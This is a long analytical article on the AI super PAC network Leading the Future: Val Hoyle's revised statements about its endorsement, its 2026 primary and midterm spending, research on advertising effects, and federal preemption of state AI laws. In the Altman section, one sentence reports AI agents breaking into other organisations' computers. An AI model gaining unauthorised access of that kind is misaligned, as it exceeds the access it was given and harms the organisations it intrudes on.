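Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment. Shortly afterwards, Hoyle issued a new statement. It began, "I refuse to ignore industry and deny workers a seat at the table," and called for "a broad federal framework based on common sense". The statement went through several more revisions. In the most recent version, Hoyle said the group had endorsed her because it was "working to build a broader coalition around AI regulation", and that she didn't believe in ignoring the industry.

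Hoyle's position on AI changed fairly little. She wanted regulation and protection for workers throughout, although her last response added a worry that the United States might get "left behind". Her office's description of Leading the Future changed more. At first Walrod hinted that the group did not advance the common good. By the end Hoyle described its motives in flattering terms, close to those the group uses for itself.

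Hoyle's own first comments were milder than "distanced" suggests. Leading the Future could have agreed with most of them, since it also says it wants AI regulated. Transformer reasonably read them as criticism, because many people suspect the group's donors of caring more about the industry's growth than about jobs. The clearest criticism came from Walrod.

### Why the statements changed

Transformer reported the order of events, but neither Hoyle nor Leading the Future explained the change. Presumably, a reporter's call prompted someone at the group to phone Hoyle's office and ask what was going on.

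The wording of Hoyle's last statement gives that guess some support. It included the phrase "a broader coalition", and Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, had said the group wanted "a broad coalition of policymakers". But Axios had published Vlasto's remark on 8 May, so her staff could have found the phrase there without speaking to anybody.

The published versions came closer to how the group describes itself, which looks more like an attempt to repair a relationship than a correction. Hoyle's staff might also have realised by themselves that the first answer was incomplete, since she had filled in a questionnaire for the group's nonprofit before the endorsement, but they could have corrected that without praising the group.

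What she feared losing is less clear. Think Big had already reported most of its total spending on her. The network was attacking Alex Bores in New York at the time, and any Democrat could see how its opposition might hurt a candidate. But Hoyle's primary was days away, and her main challenger had very little money. She may have wanted to stay on good terms with an industry she would be dealing with in Congress for years.

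Menendez's representatives did not respond to Transformer, and Torres's spokesperson did not answer specific questions about the group's support.

### Had the group spent nothing on her?

Walrod also told Transformer that "we have not received any money from this PAC", and that the PAC had not spent any on Hoyle "to our knowledge or based on public disclosure".

The first part of the claim was true, but super PACs may not give money to candidates in any case. The second part was literally true of Leading the Future, which leaves ad buying to its affiliates.

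The claim was wrong about what the network had done for Hoyle. By the time Transformer published its report, Think Big had disclosed spending $292,419 on ads supporting her, about $17,000 more than it had disclosed by 8 May. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page of its campaign finance tracker, shows that $24.5 million of the $25.03 million the committee had raised by mid-October came from Leading the Future.

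Think Big's spending in support of Hoyle was more than a quarter of what her campaign had raised, and about four and a half times what Melissa Bird, her main primary opponent, had raised. Citation Needed lists $1.05 million raised by Hoyle and $64,800 by Bird. The same page shows no other outside spending in Hoyle's favour.

Transformer acknowledged that her team might have missed the connection between the two committees. That is possible, but anyone who searched the FEC's records for spending on Hoyle would have found Think Big, and Campaign Legal Center had described Think Big as part of the Leading the Future network on 5 May, three days before the endorsement. Vlasto also links the two committees, as his name is on Think Big's FEC report of 11 June, which covers mail and text messages supporting Torres.

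Hoyle's campaign had attracted this kind of spending in April 2022, when she first ran for the seat. A super PAC called Web3 Forward reported spending $174,170 on media that named her, according to its FEC filing. Her campaign therefore had some reason to check who else was advertising. Still, Walrod's statement seems more like a hurried answer than a careful deception, because a reporter could disprove it in a few minutes.

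Think Big's ad would not have helped her staff make the connection. The line Wieder quotes in *'I got crushed'* doesn't mention AI: "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down". Her office soon revised its statement several times.

### The questionnaire

Walrod told Transformer that the endorsement followed Hoyle's completion of a candidate questionnaire from Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. Interest groups send candidates questionnaires largely to decide whom to support, and campaigns know this when they fill them in. This makes the earlier remark that she "did not seek out the endorsement" less convincing, although she may not have approached the group, and its announcement may well have surprised her.

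The questionnaire also helps explain why a group that wants preemption supported someone who had attacked preemption. Leading the Future declined to tell Transformer why it was supporting Hoyle in particular. Her public record would have been a poor reason, so her private answers, which Transformer did not report, may have mattered more.

Answering was legal because the rules against coordination allow a candidate to tell an outside group her views on policy, as long as she does not discuss her campaign's plans or needs. A super PAC can therefore learn through an affiliated nonprofit how a candidate is likely to vote, even though it may not ask her what she wants in an ad.

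That gives the group information that voters lack. If Hoyle wrote that she could accept a federal law overriding Oregon's AI rules, people in Eugene might have wanted to know before the primary. If she wrote that she could not, the endorsement would be better evidence that the group tolerates disagreement. The group may choose other candidates differently. The ten House Republicans it endorsed later in May included several whose votes and bills already showed most of what it needed to know.

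### Her earlier attacks on preemption

In late 2025, when Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, Hoyle called the effort "outrageous", a "Big Tech backroom deal" and "government overreach". Leading the Future supported that effort. Six months later she was calling for a broad federal framework and more or less accepting the group's endorsement.

The two positions are compatible. On 26 November 2025, Hoyle and about 80 other House Democrats signed a letter, published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), opposing both the defence bill's moratorium and the executive order Trump was preparing. The signatories objected to blocking state laws "without any meaningful federal alternative in place" and offered to work on "robust federal legislation". They also praised California's SB 53, partly because it could be brought into line with a future national standard. Hoyle had therefore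 supported the idea of federal rules well before Leading the Future endorsed her.

Other signers of the letter went further. Ted Lieu of California said a week later that he did not oppose preempting state laws if Congress first set a "reasonable standard", according to Saxena (2025). Lori Trahan signed about six months before she and Jay Obernolte released their draft preemption bill. Signing the letter evidently did not commit a member to opposing every form of preemption.

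But parts of the letter are hard to reconcile with the single national rulebook the group wants. The letter defended states as "laboratories of democracy" that are closest to the people AI harms, and cited Utah, which passed an AI law in 2024 and updated it a year later to cover mental health chatbots. Those are reasons to let states keep legislating even after Congress passes a good law. Hoyle's phrase "government overreach" also sounds like an objection to federal interference itself, while "backroom deal" is a complaint about the way Republicans were pursuing it.

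In her May statements, Hoyle did not say whether her federal framework would replace state laws or only set a minimum. Walrod pointed to two bills Hoyle had co-sponsored against AI-generated election misinformation, but her support for them is little evidence of her position on preemption. Hoyle's tone had moved closer to the group's, but she had not publicly conceded the point on which they had disagreed.

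### Why the support had become a liability

The Tech Oversight Project and its partners had begun pressing Democrats about this kind of support with their letter of 15 April. They named five members who they thought should disavow it: Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The partners included disability rights and children's safety organisations as well as critics of the technology industry.

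Their complaint about the donors' support for Trump is serious in a Democratic primary, even for voters with no opinion about state AI laws. But the campaign seems to have had little immediate success. Transformer wrote in May that Hoyle would have been the first candidate to publicly distance herself from the group's endorsement, which suggests none of the five had done so. Think Big later spent $289,695 supporting Clarke.

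In Oregon, Bird had criticised Hoyle for taking corporate PAC money and promised to do everything she could to fight data centres. Campaign funding was one of the few things the two had to argue about, because they agreed on so much else. *4th District Rep. Val Hoyle faces criticism on economy* (Hansen-White, 2026) reported that both wanted to impeach Trump, abolish the immigration enforcement agency ICE and introduce Medicare for All.

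Hoyle was also under attack from Monique DeSpain, her Republican opponent in November, who was campaigning on Hoyle's violation of the rules for disclosing stock trades by members of Congress. Hoyle blamed her husband's change of retirement plans and said she had paid the $200 penalty herself. She would not have welcomed a second story about money that her office had failed to notice.

Candidates elsewhere had similar trouble, and not only those on Leading the Future's side. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina won her primary but had to defend the help she received from Public First. In California, Scott Wiener, the main author of SB 53, faced the same criticism from an opponent. Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois legislature, told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want the support of a super PAC funded by Meta. In Manhattan, Jack Schlossberg advertised that he took no money from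 AI PACs, although Ron Conway, who also gives to Think Big, had donated to his campaign.

Voters who objected to AI money evidently did not always distinguish between donors who wanted light rules and those who wanted strict ones. That was awkward for Public First, but a bigger problem for Leading the Future, whose aims were less popular.

### What the polls asked

Leading the Future's own poll and the gloomier Fox News survey measured different things, and so did two surveys by Gallup.

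| Pollster | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMG Research, for Leading the Future | 1,000 registered voters, online | AI's overall impact | 52% positive, 36% negative |
| Fox News | Voters | AI's effect on job creation | 56% hurts, 21% helps |
| Gallup, 2026 | Americans aged 14 to 29 | Whether they feel hopeful about AI | 18% hopeful |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Whether government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security | 80% yes |

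The same person might give the majority answer to the first, second and fourth questions, because they expect AI to improve medicine, fear that it will eliminate jobs, and want the government to regulate it. The group's question is the broadest and lets respondents weigh the benefits against the harms. The Fox News question is about the harm that worries people most.

The 18 per cent figure is the least useful of these numbers for judging an election, because Gallup's respondents included 14-year-olds, who cannot vote, and a person can lack hope about AI without expecting it to do more harm than good. It does suggest that the industry has an image problem among young people. Axios, which reported the figure alongside the group's own poll, noted that audiences at graduation ceremonies had booed speakers who praised AI.

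For a Democrat like Hoyle, the jobs question was probably the most relevant. Transformer described her district as one where working-class appeals carry weight, and she had built her career on labour issues. The group's poll was also less reassuring for her than for a Republican. It found that 60 per cent of Republicans were positive about AI, compared with 52 per cent of all voters, so the share among Democrats and independents combined must have been below 52 per cent.

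None of the four questions covered whether voters would think worse of a candidate whom an AI super PAC had helped. The best evidence that they would is that candidates attacked each other over AI money and sometimes boasted of refusing it, though the candidates may have overestimated how much voters cared. Blue Rose Research, a political consultancy, found that AI was rising among voters' priorities faster than any other issue it tracked but still ranked below many others.

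Fairshake's candidates had met little criticism over crypto money in 2024, when few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency.

### The group's answer

Leading the Future did not respond directly to Hoyle's change of position. Vlasto gave Transformer much the same statement he had given Axios, saying the group was proud to support all three Democrats and was building a coalition of people who put "the politics and extremes aside". He said they would work for a national framework that creates jobs, beats China and protects children and other users.

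The coalition exists at least as a list of people the network has spent money to help. By 1 December 2026, Think Big had reported spending in support of 16 Democrats. Eleven of them were sitting members of the House, and four of those, Hoyle, Menendez, Clarke and Emilia Sykes of Ohio, had opposed the group's position by signing the November letter against blocking state AI laws.

The group may think that members who rejected a moratorium with nothing in its place would accept preemption as part of a stronger law. Lieu and Trahan had either said they would or already done so. The group may also hope that its support will soften members' opposition, and both explanations could easily be true. Hoyle's revised statements fit the second, although she had said she was open to federal legislation before the group helped her.

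Hoyle's critics wanted to know what Leading the Future expected from her in return for its endorsement. The group replied with a general statement about coalitions, which covered three candidates and did not answer that question.

### Her results in May and November

Hoyle won the primary easily. *Hoyle headed to rematch with GOP challenger DeSpain in Oregon’s 4th Congressional* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that she had nearly 78 per cent of the first votes counted on 19 May and Bird had nearly 19 per cent. In the final count, Hoyle had 75.2 per cent and Bird had 21.7 per cent.

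Bird took about 19 per cent of the votes counted by the following evening and 27 per cent of those counted later. Oregon votes by post, so some of the later ballots probably came from people who voted after Transformer's story appeared. But late voters in Oregon are often younger and more willing to support a challenger from the left, and few people in the district are likely to have read a specialist publication about AI. The story may have lost Hoyle a few votes, but the figures are not good evidence that it lost her many.

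In her campaign's announcement, *Rep. Val Hoyle Wins OR-4 Primary* (2026), Hoyle thanked supporters and rivals and promised in the headline to fight for "Workers, Rights, and Democracy".

In November Hoyle beat DeSpain by 53.7 per cent to 42.7, after winning by a little under eight points in 2024. OPB's *Democratic incumbent Val Hoyle ahead in race to represent Oregon’s 4th Congressional* (2026) described a bitter campaign in which DeSpain repeatedly called her corrupt. The article lists two grounds for the accusation: the stock trades and past donations from La Mota, a scandal-plagued cannabis company. It does not list AI money. DeSpain may have seen little advantage in raising it, since American Mission was spending millions on Republicans.

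Think Big spent nothing more on Hoyle after the primary. By December its total for Torres had reached $1.12 million and its total for Menendez $638,280, while hers was still $292,419. Forecasters rated her seat safe for November, and Think Big had five more weeks to spend before Torres's primary, so her lower total does not necessarily mean that the group punished her for her first answer.

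## Whether the spending changed results

By early July 2026, 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future's network had faced a primary and 25 had won, according to a count by CNBC. The only one who lost was Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois. CNBC listed two more backed candidates who had yet to face voters. The group also campaigned against Alex Bores in New York, and he lost.

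A group can compile a record like that without changing a single result, if it picks candidates who were going to win anyway.

### Why 25 wins out of 26 prove little

The network mostly backed the kinds of candidates who usually win primaries. In 2024, four of the nearly 400 House members who sought reelection lost their party's nomination. Trump's endorsement predicts a primary win almost as well as incumbency does. More than nine in ten of the candidates he endorsed for Congress in 2022 and 2024 won their primaries, although many were sitting members or had no serious opponent.

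At least eleven of the network's 25 winners had one of these advantages or had already won. Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez, Ritchie Torres, Jay Obernolte and Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, were defending seats they held. Julia Letlow, Kevin Hern and Andy Barr were House members whom Trump had endorsed for the Senate. Trump had already endorsed Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa when the network pledged money to them, according to Fox News. The eleventh is Kurt Alme, assuming CNBC counted him among the 25. American Mission reported no spending on him until after his primary, so his victory there is not evidence that the spending changed results.

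If each of the 26 candidates had a 95 per cent chance of winning without help, they would win 24.7 primaries on average, so 25 victories would be expected even if the advertising had no effect. If their average chance was only 80 per cent, they would win about 21 without help, and the network might have caused the other four victories.

It is hard to know how many results the spending changed, because several of the other winners were running for open seats. Jim Kingston in Georgia, for example, did not have Trump's endorsement when the network pledged to support him. But a well-funded group can commission polls before choosing candidates, so even those it backed for open seats may already have been ahead.

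Some of the margins were also far too large for advertising to explain. Hoyle won by more than 50 points and Barr by 36. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that Tom Sell won a Texas runoff by 66 per cent to 34 after American Mission spent $579,000 on him.

Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, had a weaker record in competitive races than its overall win rate suggests. Its spokesman claimed success in about 92 per cent of its 2026 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. The win rate also counts a small sum spent on a safe incumbent the same as a $64 million campaign in Ohio. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to the losing side.

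### What research on political advertising finds

Political scientists can measure the effect of advertising by showing ads to some randomly chosen voters and not to others, or by comparing similar places that saw different amounts of advertising. Both methods are better measures of that effect than counting winners.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In each, a campaign or group contacted randomly selected voters, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters who were not contacted. The average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Exceptions were rare. Contact long before an election sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect had usually faded by the time they voted.

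Kalla and Broockman found, however, that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries. Most voters in a general election rely on party labels, but the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, so a voter who knows little about them has more use for a leaflet or an ad.

Most of their experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, not television. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied television in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, using election results from 2000 to 2018. They measured how vote shares changed as one side's advantage in advertising grew or shrank. They also compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a television market's border, where similar voters saw different ads. Television advertising changed votes, mainly by persuading people rather than by raising turnout among a party's supporters. The effects were small in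 presidential elections and much larger in contests for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates.

Two studies give an idea of how much campaign ads sway voters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed ads from the 2016 presidential campaign to random groups in 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people. The average ad changed people's intended vote by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011) persuaded the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry to randomise when and how heavily it advertised in different television markets in early 2006. A week of heavy advertising raised his support by about five points, but most of the gain had disappeared a week or two later.

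These findings suggest that the network was right to concentrate on primaries. They give less support to its promise to define its Senate candidates early, because an ad in May may have little effect on a vote in late June. American Mission's ads for Letlow, which ran in roughly the last ten days before her runoff, were better timed than the ones it had promised.

They also suggest that any influence is most likely in close primaries between little-known candidates, where a few points could decide the result. An effect of that size could not have saved Hoyle's challenger or beaten Barr. Few of the network's races fit that description. Amanda McKinney's crowded August primary in Washington state was fairly similar, but she had Trump's endorsement.

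### Jackson in Illinois

Jackson was running for the Chicago-area House seat he had left before pleading guilty in a fraud case in 2013. According to Citation Needed, Think Big spent $1.4 million supporting him, more than the network spent on any other candidate it supported except Darline Graham of South Carolina.

The network's rival, Public First, spent about $1 million on ads against him through its super PAC for Democratic races. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reports that Fairshake had spent more than $800,000 against another contender, Robert Peters, which probably helped Miller too.

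Jackson's primary is a better test than Hoyle's because he could lose it, and he did. But it is one race with an unusual candidate. Voters already knew Jackson's name and his conviction, so the ads had less chance to change their opinion of him than they would have had with an unknown candidate. Public First's attacks may have cancelled out Think Big's support, or neither may have mattered much. Melissa Bean, whom Think Big supported with $1.1 million in another Illinois district, won her primary the same day. Counting these two races as one success and one failure would be as misleading as counting the 25 wins as successes.

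### Whether the attacks helped Bores

The network spent far more on the Democratic primary in Manhattan than on any other race. Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, partly as a warning. In November 2025 the group had promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians across the country who got in the way of its plans for AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

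The attack on Bores prompted even more spending in his support. Three other AI-focused super PACs spent nearly $19 million to back him (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). In the week of the vote, Politico put Public First's share at roughly $12 million. Bores lost despite having more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

Micah Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote. Observers had expected him to win, and he had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). On election night Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

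Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, thinks the attacks made Bores a serious candidate. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, made a similar argument the day before the vote. She thinks Fairshake's method worked because most voters were not paying attention to crypto, and that Leading the Future in effect bet they would not care about AI either.

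The rise in the polls is evidence, but it has several possible explanations. Bores was a little-known state legislator in a crowded race, and candidates in such races often rise as they become better known, whatever the reason. He also had the $19 million. Voters may have rallied to him because a disliked industry was attacking him, or just seen many favourable ads.

The decision to target Bores probably helped him, since it made him famous and brought in donors who might otherwise have ignored a House primary. The ads themselves may still have lost him votes. He lost narrowly enough that, with that money, he might have won if Think Big had then run no ads. But if the network had ignored him from the beginning, he would probably have finished well behind Lasher, at no cost to its donors.

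The result did little to help the industry in any case. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on building data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not crazy to argue that the group should have supported Bores.

Public First's side also made excuses for its loss. Brad Carson called it "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown that supporters of AI safety could raise money. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that people only need to spin when they have lost. Kovacevich has a point, but Carson's claim about fundraising is true, and it is relevant to whether the network could afford to spend like this again.

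Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million opposing Bores and nothing opposing any other candidate, according to Citation Needed's totals for the whole campaign. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico in June that it was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale.

### Graham in South Carolina

In the autumn the network spent heavily on one more candidate, Darline Graham, who had been appointed to the Senate in July to fill the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and was running to keep it. Other Republicans were growing wary of data centres, but she said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers".

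By Citation Needed's count, American Mission and Building the Future, the network's data-centre committee, spent a combined $5.2 million on her, part of it on her primary runoff. Counts made around election day are somewhat lower, but they all show the network spending far more on her than on anyone else it supported.

Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website under that name. The narrator of an ad from a group supporting Democrats said that "now data centers are bankrolling her campaign" (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October had the candidates tied at 48 per cent, and Andrews won.

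The money clearly gave Andrews a line of attack, but that does not mean it lost Graham the election. Her remarks in August would have let Andrews attack her over data centres even if the network had spent nothing. The network also had a reason to spend heavily because she was in trouble, so its spending may have been mostly a response to her weak position rather than a cause of her defeat. Its ads could have won her some votes, though not enough to win the election.

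Republicans lost Senate seats in other very Republican states on the same night, so the defeat in South Carolina is less remarkable than it looks.

| State | Trump's margin in 2024 | Reported AI money for the Republican | Senate winner in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Louisiana | 22 points | $1.2 million | Republican |
| Nebraska | 20 points | $263,000 | Republican |
| Montana | 20 points | At least $286,000 | Republican |
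| South Carolina | 18 points | $5.2 million | Democrat |
| Kansas | 16 points | $81,000 | Democrat |
| Texas | 14 points | None listed | Democrat |
| Iowa | 13 points | $171,000 | Democrat |

The figures for Nebraska, Kansas and Iowa come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The money in those states came from other AI groups, including Public First. Across the seven states, the Republicans held those Trump had won by 20 points or more and lost the others. With so few states the pattern could be partly luck, and the candidates differed in many ways. But given that pattern, one would have expected a Republican to lose Graham's state that night, as he did, with or without the $5.2 million.

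### Safe seats and unspent money

The network spent $37.6 million across 50 races, but only about $10 million of that went to the general election, most of it to safe seats. South Carolina was an exception to its general-election strategy, and at least a quarter of the $10 million went to Graham. Stan reports that the network finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

Sledge examined both AI networks' spending a few days before the vote and found that only 5 per cent had gone to contested general election races. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future had by then spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash. The group had enough money for a serious campaign in several of the districts that would decide control of the House, but chose not to run one.

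Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Dayen (2026) argues in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that AI's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. That would fit the network's experience with Bores.

Two other possible motives would have kept the network's autumn spending low even if AI had been popular with voters. Most House seats are safe for one party, so a group that wants friendly members gets more for its money in primaries, and the research on advertising supports that choice. A group that wants allies in both parties also has a good reason to avoid the contests that decide control of Congress, since it has to work with the winners. Neither motive explains why the network spent so much on Graham, whom it may have seen as too loyal a supporter to abandon.

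News reports after the election often treated all of the technology industry's spending as one effort. White found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, and that $74.7 million had gone to losing campaigns. But most of that money came from crypto. By her account, Leading the Future's network had spent money in only two of the twelve races, Graham's and one for a North Carolina House seat. In the House race, it spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. She lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, after Guardrails Alliance, which supports stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her.

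Stan also cites a Fortune tally in which most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs in the closest races lost. That tally includes candidates backed by Public First, which wants stricter rules. If Republicans on both sides of the AI debate lost, their positions on AI were probably not the reason. The network had also not lost every close contest. American Mission had spent $590,428 on Flint in Montana, and his race was still too close to call the next morning.

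Buckhout's race also shows how the July record could mislead. Her primary counted as one of the 25 victories, but the other party won the seat, so the network gained nothing from her primary win. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) had described her and two Texas Republicans as all but certain to enter Congress.

### The national swing and the data centres

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which Grigera Naón (2026) calls "a sweeping win" in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 it lost them in places where almost nobody had advertised about AI. This usual midterm loss is enough to explain why most of the defeated Republicans lost.

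Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that AI played a larger part and that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. The anger was real. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area, and on election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

However, a ballot measure lets people vote against a data centre without voting against a Republican. Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in the summer. A voter may dislike a nearby data centre but choose a senator because of food prices. Andrews herself promised in the same sentence to lower costs, end a war, stand up to data centres and fix health care.

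The two explanations also overlap, because electricity bills are part of the cost of living. Anger over data centres may therefore have contributed to the swing, particularly where candidates campaigned on it. Abdul El-Sayed, who called AI the most important issue of the campaign, won the Senate race in Michigan. But Democrats also won many races without saying much about the issue, and nobody has yet published a study that separates the two effects. The swing probably decided most of these contests, though anger over data centres may have decided a few of the closest.

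The network's own ads mostly avoided AI, so they could not have done much to change minds about it. But Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran ads against candidates over their records on AI.

### Access and deterrence

The network may not have needed to change results. Kovacevich thinks strategies like this are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". A member of Congress who hears that the industry spent $8 million against one critic may decide to work on other issues, and a member it helped may return its lobbyists' calls. Campaign Legal Center makes a similar argument and points to crypto as the model. After Fairshake's success in 2024, Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

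If the spending was meant to deter politicians from regulating AI, it has had few visible successes. A month after Bores lost, Obernolte and five other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, and senators were soon drafting stricter legislation. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate after months of criticising AI super PACs. Calvin said that Leading the Future had gone into the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" and come out of it as one that politicians did not fear. As an opponent of the group, he has reason to play down its influence, but Congress's actions that summer support his view.

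Some deterrence would be invisible, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. The network also still has $20 million to spend in 2028. But a threat works better when people expect the group to carry it out, and the network attacked one candidate and then stopped. That attack also showed that anyone the network targets may receive twice as much help from the other side.

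The case that the spending gained the network access to lawmakers is stronger, because it does not depend on winning close races. Even a safe incumbent may be glad of the help. But this effect is almost impossible to test so soon. The evidence will be how the members the network supported vote on AI bills, and even then it will be hard to tell whether the money changed their minds or the network chose people who already agreed with it.

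The network has said little about either motive. In March it said it was proud of its first three primary winners. After Bores lost in June, Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who favoured a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this silence about Bores as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible for his defeat. It might equally have decided that boasting about using the AI industry's money to beat a Democrat would embarrass the Democrats it was supporting.

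### Altman's verdict

In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that AI companies' spending on the midterms was clearly not working. In the interview, which ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026) reproduces in Russian, he said he did not think political spending would improve people's attitudes to AI. He thought the industry had to solve the problems that worried them, and that many people in it failed to understand this. He also tried to distance himself from the Silicon Valley investors behind Leading the Future.

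Altman judged the spending by whether it made AI more popular, but the network had always described a somewhat different goal, which was to elect people who would support a national law. It could achieve that even if the public continued to dislike AI. His remark is still striking because the president of his own company was one of the network's largest donors.

He had an interest in saying it. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* stresses that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates. By the summer, OpenAI was supporting stricter safety rules than it had before, including mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Carson claims that pressure from Public First caused the company to move away from the network. Altman may have had other reasons, such as the incidents that year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Either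 way, the network's donors can no longer assume that OpenAI's lobbyists share their goals.

### What the new Congress means for preemption

A law that overrides state AI rules without replacing them will have almost no chance of passing in the new Congress that meets in January 2027. Such a law came closest to passing in 2025, when its supporters controlled both chambers and could try to pass it in a budget bill. Scalise told CNBC in July that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do", but Democrats will now control the House.

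Congress could still pass preemption as part of a bargain like the FRONTIER Act, because Republicans can ask for it in return for their Senate votes and Trump's signature. Before the election, Kovacevich expected a Democratic Congress to work on a bipartisan AI law whatever the super PACs did.

The industry will probably have to concede more than it would have in 2026 to get strong AI rules overridden. The new members include Lasher and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who sponsored an AI law in his state legislature. Public First's side spent more than half a million dollars to help Rutinel. El-Sayed wants a federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A few members cannot dictate a bill, but they will make it harder for Democratic leaders to agree to replace strong rules with weak ones.

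The network can talk to Democrats whom Think Big supported, but some of them signed the 2025 letter against blocking state laws, and none is obliged to vote its way. Its Democratic allies will be most useful in settling the details, such as how long the override lasts and which state laws it covers.

Rogelberg suggests that a slow-moving Congress suits Leading the Future. That is true if its donors mainly want to avoid federal rules, but much less true if they want what the group says it wants, because state laws stay in force until Congress acts. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes, and legislators in other states can keep copying it.
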